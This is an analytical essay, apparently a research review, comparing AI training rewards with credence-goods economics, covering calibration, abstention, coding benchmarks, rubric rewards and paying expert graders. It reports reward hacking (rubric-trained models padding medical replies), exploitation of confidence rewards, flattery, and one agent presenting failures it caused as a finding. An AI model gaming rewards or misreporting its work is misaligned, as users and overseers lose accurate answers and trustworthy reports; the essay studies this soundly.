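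A model's abilities can also link one quality to another. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, describe models that can avoid inventing facts only by getting worse at something else. They compare this with the way one task can make another harder or easier for a worker. They also study a remedy that resembles dividing tasks between workers, in which a designer gives copies of the same model different goals and combines their outputs. For example, one copy could look for references on one topic and a second on another. They prove that this can produce results that no single copy would, but only under certain conditions.

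Theory therefore cannot determine whether rewarding one quality will harm or help another, and early evidence shows both effects. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that rewarding only correct answers improved the quality of a model's written reasoning on some tasks and reduced it on others. An unscored flaw may also change little. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that training increased the faults that the reward favoured but did not increase a fault that the reward merely failed to detect.

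### Two meanings of "verifiable"

The two fields use "verifiable" for nearly opposite things. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) attributes the idea of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to two AI projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. This method checks the result, so nobody has to show the model how to get there, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. In the credence goods literature, "verifiability" concerns the work done, and responsibility for the result is called "liability".

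A verifiable reward therefore resembles outcome liability. A process reward, which scores the steps of the model's reasoning, is the closest match to input verifiability. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts process rewards with outcome rewards, which give one score for the whole attempt, usually based only on the final answer.

| What the client or developer checks | Credence goods | AI training | What can still go wrong |
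|---|---|---|---|
| The result | Outcome liability | Verifiable reward | Needless work, overstated work |
| The work done | Input verifiability | Process reward | Too little work, needless work |

The last column is an inference from the credence goods model, not an established result about AI. If the comparison holds, a model trained only on results should have little opportunity to do too little work, provided the check is sound. But it gets the same score whether it solves a problem in ten lines or a thousand, so the score does not discourage needless work. It also gets the same score if it falsely claims to have double-checked every step, much like a mechanic who bills for work that nobody did. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a flawed argument can get full marks if it happens to reach the right answer.

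In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, outcome liability is enough by itself because experts lose money on needless work when every treatment has the same price. This fits the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, in which outcome liability was crucial to the market's efficiency. A verifiable reward is also the same for every success. But a model, unlike the expert, loses nothing by doing extra work unless the developer penalizes length, so needless work is probably a bigger danger in training than in such a market. Overstating the work done may also do more harm. Clients in the theoretical market expect overcharging and choose an expert accordingly, but a user may rely on a model's claim to have checked its sources.

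Scoring the steps as well may not solve this. Li, Ouyang and Zhang (2023), in *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, find that experts sometimes fix minor problems with major treatments when clients do not know the experts' costs, even if the experts are liable for the outcome and clients can verify which treatment they received. The scores for steps also usually come from a second trained model, which can make mistakes or reward the wrong things. And the written steps may not have produced the answer. On 18 of the 40 tasks Yu and colleagues studied, cutting the reasoning short after training barely changed the model's answer.

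## What has training on checkable results done to qualities nobody checks?

A reward that depends only on the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" the same score as a mistake. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing a date correctly, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this incentive to guess as a key limitation of verifiable rewards. But theory leaves open whether rewarding one quality harms another, and training for right answers could conceivably also teach a model to recognize what it doesn't know. Researchers can test this fairly easily, because they can use the same answer key to check both whether a model was right and whether its confidence was justified.

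### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it calls 70% certain are correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions. Each question required facts from two paragraphs, but the researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They rewarded one copy only for right answers, and another also for well-calibrated confidence. They tested both on the same kind of question and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

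| | Before training | Rewarded for right answers | Also rewarded for honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, practised kind of question | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, practised kind of question | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Right answers, other questions | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, so 0 is perfect. The right-or-wrong reward seems to have improved calibration on the practised questions and worsened it elsewhere, but stating full confidence in every answer could explain both changes. The trained copy's calibration error was 0.37 where it got 37% of the questions wrong and 0.46 where it got 46% wrong, which is what a model with full confidence in every answer would score. Before training, the model's average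 confidence was at most about 93%. Training therefore appears to have raised its confidence everywhere, while its accuracy rose only on the kind of question it had practised.

The second copy's reward was *c* − (*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is −0.40 for claiming certainty and 0.09 for claiming 30%. A model that states its true chance of being right gets the square of that chance on average, so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

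Other penalties for misplaced confidence can backfire. A logarithmic penalty, for example, has no upper limit and would give the honest 30% answer about −0.31 on average. The model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and claim no confidence in it, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a penalty with an upper limit. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models do exploit badly designed confidence rewards. Accuracy was lower than with training for accuracy alone, mainly on the harder questions. Some rewards that resist this kind of exploitation still left models relatively overconfident, and others left them relatively underconfident.

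The two trained copies started from the same model and learned from the same questions with the same algorithm, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reward unusually well. The other difference is that the second copy had practised stating its confidence, while the first did so only in the test, and some of the improvement may come from this practice. The comparison with the model before training is less informative because it cannot separate the effect of a right-or-wrong reward from that of reinforcement learning in general.

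The overconfident copy's answers still contained clues about which ones were wrong. Damani and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether each answer was right, and its calibration error was only 0.07 on the kind of question used in training. But the error rose to 0.24 on other questions, and this method requires running two large models.

### Willingness to say "I don't know"

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how often different versions of the same models left factual questions unanswered.

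| Model | Version | Questions left unanswered | Right answers on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Standard | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Trained to imitate reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Standard | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Trained to imitate reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.64 |
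| Qwen2.5 32B | Reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek | Standard (V3) | 480 | 27.5% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning (R1) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.32 |

Shared questions are those that all the compared versions attempted. The number of questions differs between the three models, so the counts can be compared only within each model.

The drop from 2,492 unanswered questions to 63 is weaker evidence against right-or-wrong rewards than it looks, because the number fell almost as far in a version that had only learned to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Any training in long reasoning may make models readier to answer. Or DeepSeek-R1 may have learned to guess from its own rewards, and the version that imitated it copied the habit. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. The count also includes every reply in which the researchers' software found no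 answer, so some of the drop may come from tidier formatting.

DeepSeek's R1 left far fewer questions unanswered than V3, but it was more accurate and better calibrated on the questions both attempted. Its accuracy was modest on the questions that only it attempted. Tu and colleagues conclude that training on verifiable rewards doesn't always have such drawbacks, and that other kinds of training can have them too.

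### Code that passes its tests

Software is the clearest case of a check that covers only part of the work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model's fix counts as correct if it passes automatic tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four project maintainers to review 296 fixes by five models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

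The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had once accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Competent reviewers therefore disagree a good deal about what is acceptable, even in a field with automatic tests. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

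Some of these fixes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. The tests had missed some errors in the code's behavior as well as some flaws that would make it harder to maintain.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write them to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but equally good fix. This probably explains little of the gap, because METR looked for such cases in 27 problems and found only one.

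Maintainers also approved more of the newer models' fixes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many fixes went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then mainly improved code quality. Approval seems to have risen about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference is uncertain. It largely disappears when only the best model at each date is counted, and it reverses in one of the three projects.

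These results show that the tests have limited coverage, but they do not show that training on tests made code harder to maintain. The five models differ in many ways besides their rewards, and METR did not compare training methods. Each model also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review.

### Gains and losses that come from measurement

Researchers need to know how much training improved the rewarded work before they can ask how it affected other work. Tu and colleagues argue that many published results cannot show this. One common mistake is to give the trained model many attempts at each problem and the original model only a few. Another is to compare scores from different versions of a test. A model can also score higher just by answering questions it used to decline.

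Tu and colleagues retested seven trained models under uniform conditions and compared the results with the published scores. The published score was higher in eight of fourteen comparisons and lower in six. One model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 46.7% to 30.9%. On a different test, another model scored 6.4 points higher than its developers had reported. On small competitions like these, random variation and technical settings alone can move a score by three to five points.

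A model may also have seen the test questions before. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each problem and had them complete the problem and answer it. One Qwen model correctly answered 58% of the problems in an older set but none from a 2025 competition. The newer problems are also harder, which may explain part of the difference, but the pattern suggests that the model had memorized many of the older ones.

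Reported losses can be equally misleading. Tu and colleagues note that in some cases where reasoning models seemed to collapse on very complex puzzles, the puzzles had no solution or the researchers had not let the models write a long enough answer.

These problems affect some comparisons more than others. Damani and colleagues also used a Qwen model, and one of their test sets was the older set that other Qwen models appear to have memorized. Memorization could raise the scores of both trained copies, but it would not easily explain why one copy was so much better calibrated than the other.

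### Transfer to other kinds of work

In Damani and colleagues' experiment, training a model on checkable questions did little for its accuracy on other kinds of question. Rewarding it for right answers raised its accuracy by 23 points on the kind of question it practised and by less than one point on other kinds. They also trained copies of the model on 15,000 mathematics problems, and these copies were only marginally better than the original at trivia, science and common sense.

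But all these tests have short answers and an answer key, so they cannot show whether learning mathematics makes a model better or worse at drafting a contract or explaining a diagnosis.

Evidence on how this training affects instruction following is mixed. Tu and colleagues cite several studies in which models became worse at following instructions after training that emphasized long reasoning or purely checkable results. They also cite Pyatkin and colleagues, who found that models tend to learn a small set of checkable instructions and struggle with unfamiliar ones, but that verifiable rewards can also improve instruction following. The effect probably depends on what developers choose to reward, since they can check directly whether a reply has the requested length or format.

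Writing is harder to check. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher at the AI research group Epoch AI asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from survey results. The first draft left out some of the survey's questions and explained the results with apparently unsupported claims. After about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, the draft still had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to start again.

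The article argues that writing will improve more slowly than coding, partly because its improvement is hard to measure. It also gives a commercial reason. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000, so companies may invest more in coding. A gap between the two skills would therefore not show that training on code had harmed writing.

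### Benchmark scores and everyday work

Epoch AI later tested models on a wider range of its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task. Staff graded the results against lists of what they would expect from a colleague.

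In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of these expectations. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks requiring judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even though it had seen many examples of Epoch's style.

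AI can still become good enough to do work that once needed a person. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try.

In November, the group tested newer versions of both models, along with four others. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of results on benchmarks, the usual tests of AI models.

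An overall index can also hide differences between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared the two models that led the October test. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering. Models with similar totals may therefore differ even on work the benchmarks cover.

Epoch's workplace tests compared finished models rather than training methods, so they provide little evidence about the effect of any particular reward. Open-ended tasks may simply be harder than checkable ones. But a client who relied only on the index would not have learned that even the leading models fell short of what Epoch expects of its staff.

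### Substitutes or complements?

Accuracy and calibration do not seem to be close substitutes. If improving one used up much of the model capacity needed for the other, rewarding honest confidence should have lowered accuracy a lot. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on the practised questions but rose by 2.3 points on others. The right-or-wrong reward probably damaged calibration because it always favoured committing to an answer. This is closer to Baker's consultant, whose client pays for padding, than to Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker, who has too little time for the machine.

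Answering and declining, by contrast, are substitutes by definition, because a model cannot do both with the same question. A right-or-wrong reward never scores declining above answering, so the large drops in unanswered questions are unsurprising, though imitation can also cause them.

The evidence for complements is weaker. DeepSeek-R1 became both more accurate and better calibrated, and newer coding models improved both on tests and in maintainers' judgment, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward. Damani and colleagues did control the training, and found that better answers on one kind of question brought almost no improvement on others. A developer therefore has little reason to assume that rewarding checkable work will improve the rest, or that it must make the rest worse.

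Calibration was also unusually easy to repair. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a similar method for medical decisions, in which the model in effect bets on its own answer. The method requires a way to tell whether the answer was right, but no examples of correct confidence levels. An answer key cannot show whether an article is clear or whether code will be easy to maintain, so a developer who wants to reward those qualities needs someone who can judge them.

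## Can expert judgement be bought when no outcome can check it?

A developer who pays a lawyer to grade a model's draft contract is buying a credence good, because the grade does not show how carefully the lawyer read the draft. In laboratory experiments, holding experts liable for the outcome was the protection that made them do enough. But graders can hardly be held liable for the outcome of a contract that nobody will sign, so developers need another way to get careful work.

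### The trade in expert grades

Several companies recruit professionals and supply them to AI developers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. Mercor has tens of thousands of experts working part-time for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). In a typical task, a model drafts a legal brief or a financial memo and the contractor grades it against a detailed rubric (Fortune, 2026). Some contractors also write the rubrics, work that Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares to designing a bar exam.

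In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally of job advertisements, showed that typical rates for law, medicine and finance on December 4, 2026 ranged from $24 an hour at the worst-paying company to $300 at the best-paying one. Some of that gap probably reflects differences in specialty and experience, and a buyer who cannot judge the work cannot easily tell how much of the gap reflects quality.

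Mercor screens applicants with an AI interview and monitors the people it hires. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) describes mandatory time-tracking software, which checks that contractors work during the hours they bill and do not have an AI do the grading. On OpenAI's projects, a second group of contractors reviews the work of the first. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox found that these reviewers look for repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions forbid AI detection software because it is unreliable. Two contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and Mercor said it immediately removes anyone it catches using it.

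In credence goods terms, time-tracking software mostly provides input verifiability. It makes it harder to bill for work that nobody did, but it cannot show whether a lawyer who had a draft open for fifteen minutes was thinking about it. In the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, input verifiability did not significantly affect undertreatment. Another contractor told Cox that they either chose between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. One anonymous account cannot show how common this is, but the software would presumably record those hours as normal work.

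Buyers may not notice poor data either. seanzcai writes in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* that researchers at AI companies often know too little about data quality, and that sellers can pass off poor data as good with little outside scrutiny. The writer sells advice on training data, and so has an interest in making buyers worry about this.

### Audits with known answers

A developer can catch careless graders by mixing in some questions whose answers it already knows. Suppose a software engineer takes fifteen minutes longer to grade an answer carefully than to skim it. At $120 an hour, care costs $30 per answer. A careful grader agrees with the developer's answer key 90% of the time, and a careless one 50% of the time. The developer checks a share *a* of all grades against the key and deducts *P* for each mismatch.

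Being careless saves the grader $30 but raises the average penalty by (0.9 − 0.5) × *a* × *P*, so care pays if *a* × *P* is at least 30/0.4, or $75. If 10% of grades are checked, the penalty for each mismatch must be at least $750. If careful experts match the key only 70% of the time, *a* × *P* must be at least 30/0.2, or $150, which doubles the penalty to $1,500 at the same rate of checking.

| Careful graders who match the key | Careless graders who match the key | Audit rate × penalty needed | Average penalty per grade for a careful grader |
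|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $75 | $7.50 |
| 70% | 50% | $150 | $45 |
| 55% | 50% | $600 | $270 |
| 95% | 80% | $200 | $10 |

The last column is a cost to the developer, because careful graders will want higher pay to offset undeserved penalties. At a 70% match, these penalties cost more than the care itself. A match rate that low is realistic in some fields. The maintainers who worked with METR approved only 68% of human fixes that their own projects had accepted.

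A company also cannot easily collect $750 from someone who earned $50 for the grade. It can withhold pay or end the contract, but losing the contract is enough of a penalty only if the grader expects to earn a lot from future grading. A well-paid lawyer with a practice may not mind losing that income very much.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with a bonus instead of a penalty. The grader answers "golden questions" with known answers and gets the bonus if they get enough of them right. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, 93% of the careful graders in the first row of the table would pass, along with 5% of the careless ones. In the second row, only 38% of careful graders would pass the same test, and the developer would need about 60 questions to separate careful from careless graders as well as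 ten questions do in the first row.

Adding questions helps less than you would expect from ordinary statistics, because graders adapt. When a test becomes more accurate, a grader who was comfortably above the pass mark can relax until they are only just above it. Liu and colleagues compare what the developer achieves with what it could achieve if it controlled the grader's effort directly. They prove that this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 removes a little under 60% of it.

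They conclude that golden questions need practically certain answers and must look like the other questions. In an experiment with 90 people, they compared ordinary-looking golden questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Mistakes on the ordinary-looking questions better predicted who was doing poor work elsewhere.

These two requirements limit what an audit can test. If a question has a practically certain answer, a grader who skims it will often get it right too. The table's last row shows this case, where the audit rate times the penalty has to reach $200. An expert may also recognize the clear cases at a glance and skimp on the difficult ones. The developer most needs an expert for the difficult cases, but it has no answer key to check those grades against.

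An audit also cannot detect a mistake that the whole profession makes, because the answer key contains the same mistake. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then discovered a bacterium that turned out to cause most of them. An audit using a 1980 answer key would have penalized a grader who approved of treating ulcers with antibiotics. Larger penalties would only have given graders a stronger reason to follow the accepted view.

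### Pay for agreeing with colleagues

A developer without an answer key can compare experts' grades with each other. The simplest scheme is to pay two physicians when their grades match, but this discourages them from reporting anything unusual. Suppose careful physicians find a serious flaw in 25% of a model's answers, though they don't always notice the same flaws. A physician who finds a flaw expects a colleague to report one 40% of the time, while a physician who finds none expects this 20% of the time. A physician who finds a flaw will therefore match the colleague 40% of the time by reporting it and 60% of the time by not reporting it.

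Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser (2005) solved this problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* with a method called peer prediction. The developer treats each grade as a forecast of the colleague's grade and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. Reporting a flaw counts as forecasting a 40% chance that the colleague will report one, and reporting no flaw counts as forecasting 20%. One possible score is 1 − (*x* − *f*)², where *f* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the colleague reports a flaw and 0 otherwise.

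If the colleague is careful and honest, a physician now scores higher by being honest too. One who finds a flaw scores 0.76 on average by reporting it and 0.72 by hiding it. One who finds no flaw averages 0.84 by saying so and 0.80 by inventing one.

However, the score gives physicians little reason to look for flaws. A careful and honest physician scores 0.82 on average, while one who reads nothing and never reports a flaw scores 0.81. A full point would have to be worth $3,000 to make up for $30 worth of care. The pay for a single grade could then vary by as much as $1,800, depending on what the colleague happened to report.

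The physicians could also settle into an uninformative equilibrium, in which their reports contain no information. If nobody ever reports a flaw, everyone scores 0.96, compared with the 0.82 they get for careful work, and nobody gains by being the first to start reading.

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, 2013) reduces this temptation with a method that rewards agreement on the same task and subtracts agreement on different tasks. Physicians who never report a flaw always agree on both, so they score zero. In the example, careful physicians agree 70% of the time on the same task and would agree 62.5% of the time on different tasks by chance, so they score 0.075 points on average. A point now has to be worth only $400 to cover the cost of care.

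But graders can still coordinate on a feature that is easy to see. Suppose they all report a flaw in each of the longest 25% of answers. They then always agree on shared answers and agree 62.5% of the time on unrelated ones, so each earns 0.375, five times the reward for careful reading. If length were an obvious cue, they could do this without conspiring.

The original form of peer prediction also requires the developer to know how often one physician's finding predicts another's. Drazen Prelec (2004) avoided this requirement in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. Each expert gives a grade and predicts what share of the others will give each grade. The score for a grade is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, which is positive when the grade is more common than the experts predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

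Suppose 30% of physicians report a flaw, but on average they predicted that 20% would. Reporting a flaw then earns log(30/20), or 0.41, and reporting none earns log(70/80), or −0.13. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. A physician who has found a flaw will expect flaw reports to be more common than colleagues predict, and so expects to do best by reporting it. If everyone gives the same uninformative grade and predicts that everyone will, the ratio is 1 and the grade earns nothing. But the theory assumes many experts, so grading one answer this way is expensive.

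Researchers have also used peer prediction on AI models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), several models answer the same question. Another model, which may be weaker, is shown one answer and predicts a second. The first answer scores well if it makes the prediction more accurate. The method relies on honest, informative answers being more useful for predicting other models' answers, so scoring does not require the correct answer. However, if models have learned the same misconception from similar text, their answers should also help predict each other.

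Schemes of this kind have the same trouble with a profession's shared mistakes. Physicians in 1980 would have honestly agreed that antibiotics were the wrong treatment for an ulcer, and earned full pay for saying so. Prelec's method might have rewarded a minority who suspected an infection, if that minority was larger than their colleagues expected, but it could not have revealed an infection that nobody suspected.

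### Pay based on the client's opinion

The developer could also pay according to its own opinion of the grade. But a client who can withhold a bonus can save money by claiming to be dissatisfied. In Bester and Dahm's model, the client pays the same total whatever they report, which removes this incentive. For example, a developer could set aside $150 per grade. The grader would always get $100, and the other $50 would go to the grader if the developer was satisfied and to charity if not.

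This would give the developer no reason to lie, but the developer's judgement of the grade still wouldn't be worth having. In Bester and Dahm's model, the client finds out whether the cheap treatment worked. A developer who receives a grade for a legal opinion finds out only whether the grade seems plausible, and so could honestly reward graders for writing long and confident explanations.

Paying for approval can also distort the advice itself. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows this with a model in which a manager cannot check a worker's report against the truth, and so compares it with the manager's own impression. This gives the worker a reason to investigate, because a careful investigation of the same facts will tend to agree with the manager's impression. But if the worker also has some idea of what the manager thinks, the worker does best by shifting the report towards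 that opinion.

Suppose a lawyer reads a draft closely and thinks it deserves 4 out of 10, but the developer has called it the model's best work yet, which suggests an 8. If the lawyer is paid more for a grade closer to the developer's opinion, the lawyer's best strategy is to guess that opinion. Giving equal weight to the lawyer's own reading and the developer's remark would produce a 6. The developer can't distinguish this from a 6 that reflects the lawyer's own judgement, and so doesn't learn that the lawyer thought the draft deserved a 4.

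Stronger incentives make the worker investigate harder but also conform more to the manager's opinion. Prendergast concluded that a firm may prefer weak incentives if it needs honest information, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner prefers to pay the builder a fixed fee. Another remedy is to hide the manager's opinion, since workers who don't know it can do no better than report what they found. Developers can do this fairly easily with graders by not telling them which model wrote an answer or what the developers think of it.

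A user's opinion is much harder to hide from a model, because people often state their views in the question, as when someone asks why their business plan is so promising. If training rewards the model for replies that users like, the model is in the position of a worker who knows what the manager thinks. This is one explanation of why models flatter people. It doesn't require the model to want approval, because training makes the replies users liked more likely.

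Cox reports that OpenAI pays contractors to rate replies to real ChatGPT users, and that the contractors check for excessive flattery, among other things. A contractor has less reason than the user to enjoy praise of the user's business plan. But a contractor who shares the user's mistaken belief will not notice that the model should have corrected it. A developer with no medical training would have similar trouble noticing an error about ulcers that all physicians share, because it probably learned about ulcers from them.

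### How experts write rubrics

Experts can write a rubric for an AI judge to apply instead of grading each answer themselves. A developer can review the criteria, and any reader can see why an answer lost points. But the experts still have to write the rubric carefully, and their employer may be unable to tell whether they did.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work this can take. The test of AI models has 130 tasks from 35 occupations and 4,631 yes-or-no criteria, about 36 per task. The researchers recruited experts through two online platforms, and the experts sketched tasks from their own fields. They then used AI to help expand the sketches into complete tasks with reference files and criteria. An AI auditor checked the tasks, human experts revised them, and several AI models attempted them. The researchers kept a task only if the models, between them, satisfied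 more than 90% of its criteria. About 71% of the tasks passed all three stages.

JobBench links the criteria in chains and gives a model credit for a chain only if it passes every criterion in it, so a model cannot earn points for a correct conclusion based on a wrong calculation. The criteria must also be precise enough that two graders could not reasonably disagree about them. This precision makes the verdicts more reliable but may reduce coverage. Experts can agree on whether a report flags every water sample above a legal limit, but perhaps not on whether its tone will alarm people unnecessarily. Selecting tasks that current models can largely solve may also remove criteria that only a person could meet.

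Experts do not fully agree even on whether an answer meets a written criterion. HealthBench, a large set of expert rubrics for medicine, and PRBench, a similar set for professional fields such as law and finance, provide some evidence of this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading AI models with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79 and 81 on a measure that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight, where 100 is perfect agreement. These scores are within the range that HealthBench and PRBench report for agreement between human graders.

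AI judges therefore seem to apply a rubric about as consistently as people do. But this agreement is only about whether an answer meets a criterion. Two physicians may agree that a reply recommends a blood test and still disagree about whether it should recommend one.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Developers usually turn a rubric into a reward by adding up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and dividing by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for a question about a sick baby has six criteria of equal weight. One is deciding correctly whether the baby needs urgent care, and the other five are routine advice, such as giving fluids. An answer that gets the decision right but includes only two pieces of advice scores 3/6, or 0.50, while an answer that gets the decision wrong but includes all the advice scores 5/6, or 0.83.

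*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training exploits this weakness. After training on medical questions with rewards of this kind, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, up from 26.6. But its score on separate criteria, written by physicians, about whether a reply gets the key decision right for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

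The length was more a symptom than a cause, since shortening the replies by 42% did not improve their score on the physicians' criteria. A test on the untrained model's replies showed more directly what the reward encouraged: mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rephrasing a reply without changing its meaning changed the reward by about as much as that deletion.

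Mahmoud and colleagues separated two possible causes: a judge that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves things out. They trained models with either a weak or a strong AI judge. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check the criteria for which the judge had just begun to give credit. With the weak judge, the share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion.

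The other problem remained even with a better judge. The three leading models compared answers from before and after training with the strong judge. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the medical rubrics, but chose the original model's on 78.4% without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

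This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for avoiding something. Experts can list the facts an answer should mention, but not all the ways it might mislead. The model resembles the consultant in Baker's example, whose client pays by the page. Mahmoud and colleagues note that they did not test this explanation by changing the rubric weights and training again.

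Both experiments used fairly small models and relied on AI judges to decide which answers were better. Rubrics also worked well in some fields. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, both AI judges worked without a rubric and strongly preferred the trained model's writing to the original's. In science, one judge nearly always preferred the trained model's answers, while the other nearly always preferred the original's. Whether training on a rubric improves the work therefore depends on the field and, in science, on the judge.

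One fix is to give credit only for complete groups of criteria, as JobBench does with its chains. In the example of the sick baby, suppose the urgent-care decision and two pieces of advice form one group, and the other three pieces of advice form another. The reply with the wrong decision then drops from 0.83 to 0.50, but a reply that completes only the first group also gets 0.50. Wrong decisions lose more credit, but a model can still make up for them by meeting other criteria. In the experiment, the best version of this method raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the 54.1 before training.

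Other researchers make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step, so the list keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training.

These methods can correct criteria that are vague, incomplete or easy to satisfy without doing better work, but they cannot correct experts' mistaken beliefs. A 1980 rubric for ulcer advice might have awarded points for recommending rest and antacids and deducted them for prescribing antibiotics. Even if the criteria had been clear and every physician had agreed on every verdict, training with a judge that applied them more accurately would only have made the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

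## What makes a training signal cheap or expensive?

An expert charges for every grade, while a test suite costs almost nothing to run once it is written. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) predicts that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it will be to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some claims are much harder to check than to make, such as the claim that a new diet works, which anyone can make in seconds but which takes years to test.

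Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A developer can check many solutions at once.
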